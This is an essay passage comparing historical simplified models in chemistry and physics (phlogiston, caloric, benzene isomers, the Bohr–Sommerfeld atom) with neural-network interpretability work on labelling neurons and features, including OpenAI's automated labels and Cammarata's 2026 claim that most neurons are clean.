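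Argument also cannot show that a given omission is harmless. By Strevens's criterion, the bracket account may leave out the network's 5,000 other units if they make no difference to the closing of brackets, but someone still has to find out whether they do.

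## The record of simplified models in chemistry and physics

Chemists and physicists have often had to decide how far to believe a simple model of something they could not see. We know the outcome of many of these cases, so we can check which parts of each model the evidence supported at the time.

### Phlogiston

Early in the eighteenth century, Georg Ernst Stahl taught that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes during burning. In this theory, a metal that crumbles to powder when heated in air has also lost its phlogiston. Chemists called the powder a calx and the process calcination. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so they reasoned that it must be rich in phlogiston, which explained why heating a calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. They also believed that breathing releases phlogiston and that air can hold only so much of it, which explained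 why a candle goes out and a mouse dies in a sealed jar. The theory brought burning, calcination, smelting and respiration under one idea.

The phlogiston theory also led to a surprising prediction. By 1783 Joseph Priestley had come to think that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If so, a calx heated in the gas should absorb it and become metal. He used a large lens to focus sunlight onto lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air, and the calx took in the gas and turned into lead.

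Phlogiston theory held that a metal loses phlogiston when it becomes a calx, but the calx weighs more than the metal. In modern terms, 207 grams of lead combine with 16 grams of oxygen, a gain of nearly 8%. Chang (2010) points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that only a few chemists responded by giving phlogiston a negative weight. Others accepted Antoine Lavoisier's claim that the metal absorbs something from the air, but held that it releases phlogiston at the same time. Richard Kirwan thought the absorbed material was water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). But calxes free of carbon gave off no fixed air at any temperature, and Kirwan eventually abandoned the theory.

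Henry Cavendish's version of 1784 was much harder to fault. He took hydrogen to be water with phlogiston added, and oxygen to be water with phlogiston removed. Write W for water, P for phlogiston and C for what remains of a metal without its phlogiston. Leaving quantities aside, calcination is then

metal + oxygen = (C + P) + (W − P) = C + W.

In Cavendish's account, the phlogiston cancels out, and the calx is heavier than the metal because it contains water. If phlogiston weighs nothing, weighing cannot distinguish this account from Lavoisier's, in which the metal absorbs oxygen. Cavendish said it would be very difficult to settle the matter by experiment.

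Priestley's result did not settle it either. Lavoisier explained that the hydrogen had taken oxygen out of the calx and formed water with it. Priestley had seen no water in his first experiment, which he had set up over water. He repeated it over mercury and the water appeared. But Cavendish's theory also implied that water would form:

calx + hydrogen = (C + W) + (W + P) = (C + P) + 2W = metal + water.

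Chang uses this history for a partial defence of phlogiston. He argues that the theory should be judged by whether it fitted the evidence worse than its rival, and Lavoisier's theory had serious faults. Lavoisier thought oxygen was the essence of acidity and expected hydrochloric acid to yield some, although it contains none. He also thought the heat of burning came out of oxygen gas, yet gunpowder burns well without air, using oxygen already in the solid. Chang finds no important prediction made by Lavoisier's side after 1783 that Cavendish's theory could not match. He also lists two dozen chemists and natural philosophers, including James Watt, who resisted Lavoisier or remained undecided. Elsewhere, Chang claims that chemistry would have benefited from keeping phlogiston longer. *Scientific Rationality* (2017) disputes those benefits, but allows that keeping a theory and dropping it may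 both be rational.

Chang seems right about what a chemist could have known in 1784, but phlogiston still doesn't exist. Chemists have kept the theory's grouping, treating burning, rusting and respiration as one kind of reaction and smelting as its reverse. The theory's ability to organise these processes was good evidence that they belong together, but poor evidence about what passes between the metal and the air. An account that traces many of a network's behaviours to one feature could likewise be right that the behaviours share a mechanism but wrong about what it is.

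### Caloric and Carnot's theorem

Lavoisier's table of elements included caloric, a weightless fluid of heat. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, notes that scientists used caloric to explain the conduction and radiation of heat, the role of heat in chemical reactions, and several problems with thermometers. In this theory, caloric can move from one body to another, but nothing creates or destroys it.

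Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to correct Newton's method for calculating the speed of sound, which gives about 280 metres per second in air at 0°C instead of the true figure of about 331. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air warms and resists compression more. His correction multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of 1.4, the ratio of the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume, which gives about 331.

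In his 1824 work on heat engines, Sadi Carnot thought that caloric drives a steam engine by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, as water drives a mill by falling over a wheel. He compared real engines with an ideal reversible engine, which can also run backwards, using the same amount of work to carry the same heat back to the boiler. His theorem is that no engine working between two given temperatures can do more work than the reversible engine does with the same heat from the boiler.

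Carnot's proof supposes that an engine better than the reversible one exists and takes 900 units of caloric from the boiler. Part of its work would be enough to run the reversible engine backwards, returning all 900 units to the boiler. Some work would be left over and nothing else would have changed, so the two machines together could produce work for ever out of nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible, so the best possible performance depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else.

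The proof assumes that all the heat leaving the boiler arrives in the condenser, which is false. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate. In modern thermodynamics, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300, the share is one third. Of 900 joules taken from the boiler, at most 300 become work and 600 reach the condenser. The caloric theory implied that all 900 would.

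Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the proof around 1850. In an example where the supposedly better engine takes 900 joules from the boiler, it turns 400 into work and passes 500 to the condenser. The reversible engine, running backwards, uses 300 joules of work to draw 600 from the condenser and return 900 to the boiler. Together, the engines leave the boiler unchanged and turn 100 joules of heat from the condenser into work. The energy now balances, so the old objection to perpetual motion no longer applies. Clausius and Thomson needed a new principle, the second law of thermodynamics, one form of which rules out an engine that does work only by cooling a single body.

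Carnot's conclusion therefore survived the loss of a premise his argument had relied on, because a different premise could support it. It would have been a mistake to treat the theorem's success as evidence for the fluid, or to discard the theorem when physicists rejected the fluid.

### Counting isomers

By the 1860s chemists were drawing structural formulas, with letters for atoms and lines for the bonds between them. Many doubted that these drawings showed how atoms were really arranged. But chemists could use a drawing to predict how many isomers (different compounds made of the same atoms) should exist, and they could test the prediction by counting isomers in the laboratory.

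In a molecule with the formula CH₂X₂, a carbon atom holds two hydrogen atoms and two atoms of some other kind, X. If these four atoms sit at the corners of a flat square with the carbon in the middle, the Xs can be at neighbouring or opposite corners. Turning the square can't change one arrangement into the other, so there should be two compounds. If the atoms sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, a solid with four identical triangular faces, there should be only one compound, because an edge joins every pair of corners and turning the solid can bring any edge to the place of any other. Chemists found only one, for instance when X is chlorine. Jacobus van 't Hoff and Joseph Le Bel independently proposed the tetrahedral arrangement in 1874.

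A missing compound is rather weak evidence, because chemists may have failed to make the second form, or the two forms may have turned into each other too quickly to be separated. Carbon atoms with four different groups attached gave better evidence. The flat square allows three forms of such a compound, depending on which group sits opposite a given one, and each form is identical to its mirror image. The tetrahedron allows two forms, which are mirror images of each other. Chemists knew of such pairs, including two forms of lactic acid that turn polarised light in opposite directions. Nobody could have separated them if the groups on the carbon kept changing places. Van 't Hoff also predicted mirror-image forms of certain allenes, compounds with two double bonds side by side, and chemists confirmed this some sixty years later, in 1935.

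In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the six carbon atoms of benzene, C₆H₆, form a ring, with a hydrogen on each. In 1869 Albert Ladenburg put them instead at the corners of a triangular prism. In both formulas all six positions are equivalent, so replacing one hydrogen should give a single compound, as it does. The fifteen ways to choose two hydrogens to replace fall into three groups in both formulas, and chemists found three compounds, which they named ortho, meta and para.

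Wilhelm Körner extended the method by adding a third X to each of the three compounds and counting the products. In the table, mirror images count as one compound.

| Isomer | Place of the two Xs on the hexagon | Place on the prism | Ways to choose them | Compounds after adding a third X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortho | Neighbouring corners | Diagonally across a rectangular face | 6 | 2 |
| Meta | One corner between them | Along an edge of a triangular end | 6 | 3 |
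| Para | Opposite corners | Along an edge between the two triangles | 3 | 1 |

The hexagon and prism formulas give the same counts, so a chemist could use Körner's results to tell which compound was which, but not to choose between the formulas. The counts had a likelihood ratio of 1, so by the rule for updating odds, they left the odds between the two formulas unchanged.

Read literally, Kekulé's own drawing of benzene matched the known isomers less well than the prism did. It had alternating single and double bonds, so two neighbouring substituents could have either kind of bond between them, which implied two ortho compounds instead of one. In 1872 Kekulé suggested that the bonds continually change places, which brought the number of isomers back to three. This looked like an ad hoc fix, but it was close to the truth, since all six bonds in benzene are alike.

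Chemists eventually chose between the hexagon and the prism by testing properties on which the two formulas differ. If benzene were a solid prism, a compound with two Xs placed diagonally across a rectangular face would not match its mirror image, so ortho compounds should come in left-handed and right-handed forms, but no one found any. The two carbons that carry the Xs in an ortho compound are bonded to each other in the hexagon but not in the prism. In the 1880s Adolf von Baeyer added hydrogen to benzene compounds until only a simple six-carbon ring was left, which showed that ortho groups sit on neighbouring carbons. Kathleen Lonsdale's X-ray work of 1929 showed a flat, regular hexagon. In 1973 Thomas Katz and Nancy Acton made the compound that Ladenburg had drawn, which is a different substance from benzene.

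Heat measurements also contradicted the fixed double bonds. Adding hydrogen to one double bond in a six-carbon ring releases about 120 kilojoules per mole, so three separate double bonds should release about 360, but benzene releases about 208. Chemists kept the ring because several kinds of evidence supported it, whereas the alternating bonds in the same drawing had never had such support.

### The Bohr atom

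In Niels Bohr's model of 1913, the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its energy in electronvolts (eV) is

E = −13.6/n².

The atom emits light when the electron drops to a lower orbit. For a drop from n = 3 to n = 2, the light carries away

13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 eV.

The wavelength in nanometres is 1,240 divided by this energy, or about 656, which is where hydrogen's red line lies.

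The agreement between Bohr's model and hydrogen's spectral lines is weaker evidence than it looks, because Johann Balmer had found the pattern of the lines in 1885 and Bohr knew what he had to derive. Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, describes how Bohr at first adjusted his assumptions to obtain this pattern. More impressively, Bohr calculated the constant in the formula for the lines from the electron's charge and mass and Planck's constant, and came within one percent of the measured value.

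Stronger evidence began as an objection. Astronomers had seen certain lines in the star ζ Puppis, and Alfred Fowler had produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. As Bohr noted in *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913), people had attributed the star's lines to hydrogen because they fitted its numerical pattern so neatly. Bohr assigned them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which makes every energy four times as large. A drop from n = 6 to n = 4 in ionised helium then gives

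4 × 13.6 × (1/16 − 1/36) = 1.89 eV,

the same as hydrogen's red line. Fowler replied that the measured factor was 4.0016, and that the difference from 4 was too large to be experimental error.

Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, so that it stayed still. In fact the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass m with the reduced mass mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as the electron and the helium nucleus 7,294 times, so the factor becomes

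4 × (1 + 1/1,836)/(1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163.

*The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, from the American Institute of Physics, gives the same figure and reports that Fowler accepted the agreement. The correction puts the helium line about 0.27 nanometres from hydrogen's red line. Bohr could not adjust the correction the way Kirwan adjusted phlogiston, because both masses were already known. When Einstein heard the result, he said that Bohr's theory "must then be right".

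The Bohr model puts electrons in orbits, but in modern quantum mechanics they have none. Even before that theory replaced it, the model failed on neutral helium, which has two electrons. In the simplest arrangement, they sit at opposite ends of one circular orbit. Their repulsion reduces the effective nuclear charge on each from 2 to 1.75, so the total energy is −2 × 13.6 × 1.75², or −83.3 eV. With one electron gone, the energy is −54.4 eV. Removing an electron should therefore take 28.9 eV, but it takes 24.6. This prediction was wrong by 17%, although the model was correct to five figures for one electron. Physicists tried many other arrangements over the next decade without success.

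Arnold Sommerfeld's extension of the model is stranger. According to Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, Albert Michelson had found in 1887 that hydrogen's red line is really two lines very close together. This splitting is called fine structure. In 1916 Sommerfeld allowed the electron to follow ellipses as well as circles, and took account of relativity, which makes a fast electron heavier. To a good approximation, his energies in electronvolts are

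E = −(13.6/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)],

where α is about 1/137 and k runs from 1, for the most elongated ellipse, to n, for a circle. At n = 2 the two possible energies differ by 0.000045 eV. Friedrich Paschen measured the lines and wrote to Sommerfeld that they agreed everywhere with his theory.

In 1928 Paul Dirac's quantum theory produced exactly the same full formula as Sommerfeld's. But Dirac's theory contains no orbits, and physicists now attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, an intrinsic angular momentum that Sommerfeld knew nothing about. Suslov reports that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger called it an accident.

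The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld made two mistakes, leaving out the electron's wave behaviour and its spin, and that they cancelled. According to *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025), Schrödinger's relativistic equation, which includes the waves but not the spin, gives a total splitting at n = 2 of about 0.00012 eV, 8/3 times the correct value. Correcting only one mistake made the prediction much worse. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) compares the case with Paul Drude's theory of metals. Drude's electrons hold about a hundred times too much heat and have a mean squared speed about a hundred times too low, and these errors nearly cancel in the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity.

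In 2012 Vickers thought that almost certainly nothing true in Sommerfeld's theory could explain its success, but he later changed his mind. In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (2018), he argues that the old and new theories share enough structure to account for the match. He considers talk of two separate errors misleading, because nobody can remove spin from Dirac's theory and see what difference it makes. He also shows that the success was less complete than its reputation suggests. The formula gives only the energies, and physicists needed a further rule to determine which drops between them occur. They considered six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, and none fitted all the observed lines.

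Whichever explanation is right, Sommerfeld's formula accurately predicted values he had not built into it, even though the orbits it assumed do not exist. Numerical precision is therefore weaker evidence that a model is correct than one might expect. If the errors did cancel, only a check on the intermediate steps could have revealed it, and nobody could measure those steps in 1916.

### Laudan's argument and the selective replies

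Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is good reason to think it is at least approximately true, including what it says about things nobody can observe. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan replied with a list of twelve successful theories that relied on things we now think don't exist, including the theories of phlogiston, caloric and the ether that was supposed to carry light. He argued that a theory can't be even approximately true if its central objects don't exist, so success is not a reliable sign of approximate truth.

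Laudan also denies that truth reliably brings success. Atoms are real, but most chemists in the eighteenth century abandoned atomic theory because it explained so little. Like Chirimuuta, he complains that "approximately true" has no clear meaning. On one definition, a theory is approximately true if more of its consequences are true than false. A theory could meet that definition even if every consequence tested so far were false.

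Philosophers often use such lists to argue that because most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too. Stanford (2003) traces this argument, known as the pessimistic induction, from Pierre Duhem and Henri Poincaré to Laudan. But a list of failures doesn't show how often false and true theories succeed. Suppose, to invent some figures, that there have been 1,000 false theories and 100 true ones, and that 5% of the false theories and 90% of the true ones succeed. Then 50 successful theories would be false, more than enough to fill Laudan's list, but 90 of the 140 successful theories, or 64%, would be true. The list does refute the claim that only a true theory could have succeeded.

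Realists have mostly responded by becoming selective about what to believe. John Worrall, who defends structural realism, believes a theory's mathematical relations but gives up its claims about the things they relate. His main example is Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light, which physicists kept after abandoning the ether. Stathis Psillos would believe only the assumptions that a successful prediction needed. Laudan had anticipated such replies. He said that if tests support only some parts of a theory, its success may give no reason to believe the deepest parts, which realists most wanted to defend. This objection weakens realism as a general philosophy, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which parts of an account to believe.

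The replies do unevenly on the cases above.

| Success | What survived | Did the false part do any work? |
|---|---|---|
| Priestley makes lead from its calx | Hydrogen turns the calx into metal | Yes, he expected it because he took hydrogen to be phlogiston |
| Laplace's speed of sound | The corrected equation | No, he needed only that quick compression warms air |
| Carnot's theorem | The theorem | Yes, but another principle can replace it |
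| Counts of benzene isomers | The six-carbon ring | No, fixed double bonds would have spoiled the count |
| Bohr's factor for ionised helium | The energies and the reduced mass | In part, but the factor needs only the way energy depends on charge and mass |
| Sommerfeld's fine structure | The whole formula | Yes, from beginning to end |

Psillos's defence works best for the speed of sound, which he discusses himself, and for benzene. Carnot's theorem shows that he needs to distinguish the assumptions a scientist used from those the result required. Vickers thinks this sort of defence might work for Bohr's helium prediction. It works least well for Sommerfeld, because his derivation relied on the orbits he assumed.

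Worrall's structural realism appears to handle that case better, since the formula survived unchanged. But Stemeroff (2022) argues that a mathematical structure represents something physical only within a wider theory, which may be lost. For example, Sommerfeld's k measured the angular momentum of an orbit, but in Dirac's theory the number in the same place in the formula includes the electron's spin. Structural realism also helps little with phlogiston theory, which had hardly any mathematics to preserve.

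Stanford's main objection to the selective replies is that realists pick out the parts that deserved belief only after later science has shown which ones lasted. The objection is serious, but contemporaries could partly address it by asking whether a rival without the doubtful part would pass the same tests. Cavendish did this when he saw that weighing could not decide between phlogiston and oxygen, and anyone comparing the prism and hexagon structures for benzene could see that counting isomers could not decide between them. This check works only if someone has thought of the rival. In 1916 nobody had a theory without orbits that gave Sommerfeld's formula, so the orbits would have passed too.

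### Comparisons with interpretability

Writers on AI often compare neural networks with steam engines, which engineers built and improved for a century before anyone could explain them properly. They mean the comparison to be encouraging, since thermodynamics eventually explained the engines. Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly assuming that heat was a conserved fluid. This suggests that a useful general result about networks might also come from a mistaken picture of how they work.

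*Interpretability through two lenses* likens the search for features and circuits to traditional biology, which catalogues individual discoveries, and recommends that researchers also look for simple general laws, as physicists do. Thermodynamics, for example, describes a gas well with a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, despite its enormous number of molecules. One reader objects that such a quantity would be too coarse for safety work, because an average over millions of weights would not reveal whether a one-sentence rhyme can make a network ignore its safety training. The objection seems sound for rare failures. Simple general laws may also be rarer in networks than in gases, because gas molecules are nearly interchangeable, whereas training gives different units different jobs.

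Chris Olah of Anthropic has suggested that much of what is inside neural networks may be like dark matter in astronomy, effectively impossible to observe. In a 2017 talk, the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because its methods worked without anyone knowing why. He was talking about how people build networks rather than how they explain them.

*Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, by a physicist, asks why people regard a successful physics theory as true but not a language network that predicts text equally well. One answer is that physicists can reuse their theory's particles and fields elsewhere, for instance to explain stars, while nobody can use a language network's parts to work out how human nerve cells connect. The essay adds that the contrast is not sharp, since scientists also run simulations as black boxes and look for patterns in the results. The essay is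 about whether a network is a true theory of human language, but reuse is also a helpful test of whether someone's account of a network is true. Bohr's energy levels, for example, remained useful outside his model, but his orbits did not.

The main difference between these cases and neural networks is access. Nobody in 1870 could inspect a molecule. Kekulé could not look at two carbon atoms to see whether they shared a bond, or break that bond and leave everything else alone. Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network, change any of them, and run the same input again. If an account gives the right output only because two errors cancel, as Sommerfeld's may have done, researchers can compare it with the network's activations at each step and find where they differ. They can use the same method to test two rival accounts that agree on every output, while chemists had to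 wait sixty years for X-rays to make such a test possible.

Having the numbers is not enough to know what they mean. Lavoisier and Cavendish could read the same balance and disagree about what it had weighed. Chemists also had an advantage that interpretability researchers lack. All benzene molecules have the same structure, so chemists only had to work it out once, but an account of one network may not hold for its next version.

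## Evidence from describing what neurons and features respond to

Most published descriptions of neurons and features are based on examples of what activates them. Collecting these examples is practical for every unit in a large network, but it is easy to overestimate how well they support a description.

### Writing a label and scoring it

To describe a unit, researchers run a large collection of text or photographs through the network, pick out the inputs that activate the unit most, and write a short label for what those inputs have in common. They can score the label by asking someone who has not seen the unit's activations to predict them on other inputs using the label. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the score. A language model often both writes the labels and makes the predictions, because writing hundreds of thousands of labels by hand would take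 too long.

A label's score depends heavily on the test inputs. In an invented example, researchers record one unit's activity on 100,000 tokens of text. They label the unit "baking" because 19 of the 20 tokens on which it is most active come from passages about baking. The label fits the unit's activity across all 100,000 tokens less well.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
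| Text about baking | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Other text | 1,500 | 97,700 | 99,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the tokens the label covers on which the unit is active, here 500/800, or 62.5%. (This is a different sense of the word from precision as an explanatory virtue.) Recall is the share of the unit's active tokens that the label covers, here 500/2,000, or only 25%, even though the label fits 95% of the strongest activations.

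A common score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones. If we treat the unit as either on or off, the baking label has a correlation of about 0.39 over all 100,000 tokens. Suppose the researchers test it only on the 20 tokens that activate the unit most strongly and 20 random ones, and that none of the random tokens activates the unit or concerns baking. The same label would then have a correlation of about 0.95.

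The 1,500 activations that the label misses may, however, be too weak to matter. If the activations on baking average 8 and the others average 1, baking accounts for 4,000 of the 5,500 total, or 73%. A researcher who ignored everything below 4 might find the label nearly perfect. Whether it is reasonable to ignore weak activations depends on whether later parts of the network use them, which researchers can't learn by recording the unit.

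Researchers can at least look at examples from a neuron's whole range of activation, not only the strongest. *Curve Detectors*, an article about neurons in an image-recognition network, sorted example photographs by how strongly they activated each neuron. The weakly activating photographs showed edges and angles. The article treats these as a natural extension of detecting curves and concludes that any second function would have to be rare. This is much better evidence than a page of top examples, but it depends on the researchers' judgment that an edge is close enough to a curve.

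When researchers score a label on the same text they used to write it, a good score supports only the first of the four claims, that the account summarises what they recorded. A good score on new text supports the second claim, prediction, for text of that kind. Both scores concern the unit's activation, not the network's output. Neither is evidence for the third claim, that the unit causes anything, and a label for one unit isn't meant to be a complete account.

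### How automated labels have fared

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, a language network. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in each of four text collections, which included Wikipedia articles, books and Quora questions. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one collection but a different theme in another.

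"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the fact that each collection of text covers only a narrow slice of English, and so only a small region of the network's possible activations. Similarly, someone who lists the ten most northerly towns in Italy will find them all in the Alps and may conclude that "north" means mountains, although the same list for Spain consists of places by the sea. Adding more Italian towns would not correct the mistake. A label can likewise keep passing tests on text similar to the text used to write it, even if it fails on other text.

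In 2023, OpenAI automated the whole procedure for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language network from 2019. GPT-4, a much larger network, read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a label. It then used the label alone to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts, and the researchers scored the guesses by their correlation with the real activations. On a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) scored above 0.7, so the guesses accounted for about half of the variation in their activations. On random excerpts alone, only 732 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.7. The random test is rather harsh, because a neuron may hardly be active in a few random excerpts, but the gap also shows how much favourable excerpts can raise a label's score.

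As Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the score can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something that merely goes along with it. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues checked the labels that had scored best. They took a label to mean that the neuron is active on all the text the label covers and on no other text, and found high error rates by that standard. When they changed the neurons' activations, they found little or no sign of the effects the labels suggested.

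Labels for sparse autoencoder features can be similarly unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls the excitement over a feature for "God" in a network with only 512 neurons. According to the article, closer inspection might show that a feature with such a label is active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God.

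Labellers can also disagree about the same feature. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes records of features, lists several automatic labels for one feature of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. They include "the impact, the most, the risks", a description of common function words such as "the" and "is", and a description of words found at the beginning of sentences. These labels overlap, but only the third implies that the feature activates on "Elephants" at the start of a sentence. Another labeller's working notes on the site show it choosing between "extra mile" and "extra mile service" for a feature. A narrower label may miss some of the feature's activations, while a broader one may cover text on which the feature is inactive, so choosing a label's breadth means trading recall against precision.

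### Cammarata's rereading of the evidence

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that most neurons do one main job, and that researchers had misread the famous examples of neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. He had helped to supply those examples. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he co-wrote the 2020 article *Zoom In*, which presented individual neurons as the building blocks of image-recognition networks, and started OpenAI's labelling project three years later.

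Cammarata's main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers used it to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. After thousands of hours studying the network, Cammarata looked again at a familiar grid of images, asked what one thing they might have in common, and had an answer in about five seconds. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it.

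The essay proposes that neurons come to respond to several things through what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to related things, then to things related to those. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would group unrelated things in one neuron, whereas recursive generalisation groups things for a reason that a researcher can hope to find.

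Another of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in a large language network that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. The strings were in Base64, a code that rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so that "pro" becomes "cHJv". When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. This finding is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, because anyone can decode a string and see whether he is right, whereas people may disagree about whether the front of a car is a V.

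*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points out that if a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. This doesn't show that those features are unrelated. The argument also requires a count of features, which depends on what a researcher treats as one feature. Someone who counts "cat" and "car" separately will get a higher total than someone who counts only "V shape".

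Cammarata also reported auditing Qwen3-32B, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and so can be positive or negative. He calls these two sides the neuron's poles and describes each separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in other networks, including some with trillions of weights.

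He calls the audit preliminary. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the essay's thesis as a working hypothesis, separates observations from speculation, and promises a technical paper on the language-model experiments. Outsiders can't check the percentages until such a paper explains how he drew the sample, wrote the labels and judged them.

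### From 1.7% to 90%

The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from OpenAI's project, because the two figures come from different networks and measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose labels passed a numerical test of prediction. The 90% is an estimate of the share of poles that have one main job, and according to Head Topics it depends on the thresholds chosen. A pole could have one main job by that standard even if no one could predict half of the variation in its activation.

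Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive on legal terms and negative on weather reports. It would count as one mixed neuron but two clean poles. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of a neuron lack one. The other 80–90% would have two clean poles, but some of those neurons would do unrelated jobs at the two poles.

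A closer comparison uses the same network both times. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. If the sample was typical, about 8 of those neurons would have passed OpenAI's test in 2023, compared with the roughly 350 that he now judges to have one main meaning. Chance could shift the 70% figure by about four percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

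The network has not changed, so the increase must come from better labels, an easier standard or both. Better labels quite likely account for some of it, since language models have improved a lot since GPT-4 wrote the original labels. Someone could measure their contribution by running OpenAI's 2023 scoring procedure on the new labels, with the same kinds of excerpts and the same threshold of 0.7.

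### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

Cammarata's essay offers a reply of sorts, which is to treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, on the grounds that the meanings are similar from the network's point of view. He is right that a later unit receives only one number from the neuron, and that this number alone doesn't show whether the text contained "diy" or "do it yourself". But the same would be true if the neuron responded to "diy" and "giraffe". The argument therefore shows only that the meanings share a neuron, which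 everyone already accepted, and not that they are similar.

A second reply is that a neuron may seem polysemantic only because the observer lacks the concept that unifies its responses. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a neuron that measures entropy, roughly the physical disorder of a system. An observer without that concept would see the neuron's activation rise when things get warmer and when two separate gases mix, and would conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. This is a good reason not to call a neuron a mixture too quickly, but the same defence is available for any neuron that looks like a mixture, since the unifying concept may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

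Nanda's other objections would apply even if every label were correct. He argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits, and he doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. Correct labels for two units don't tell us what the units do together. Hindustan Times gives a fanciful example in which a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

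One recent result fits this objection. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together. Groups of up to 128 neurons within a layer passed its tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of held-out prompts, for behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. This is encouraging for studying neurons directly, because the groups consist of ordinary neurons. But 128 neurons are still a lot to understand, and no group within that limit passed on nearly 90% of the prompts.

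Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, in which each solved part constrains the rest, so explaining the whole network may be easier than explaining one worrying part of it. But crossword answers constrain one another because they must share exact letters. A label as loose as "V shapes, and things related to them" would constrain its neighbours much less.

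### How far one main job can stretch

The most important question about the essay is whether any neuron could fail its test. In the "iy" example, each step is short, but the first and last items share nothing, and enough short steps can connect almost anything. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on how networks handle singular and plural, repeats some awkward cases from ResNet50, another image-recognition network. One neuron was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, another on hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and a third on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Short steps can connect lipstick to wild boars, since a lipstick is shaped like a bullet and hunters shoot wild boars with bullets. Nobody should accept that chain as the neuron's one main job, but a rule that allows related offshoots needs a reason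 to exclude it.

For the hedge mazes and terriers, one could suggest "tightly curled texture", which is at least a single visual property. That label implies a risky prediction, that the neuron should also be active on moss, sheepskin and permed hair. The label gains real support if the prediction holds. A researcher who finds that it fails and adds "but only in gardens or on animals" only adjusts the label to fit the result.

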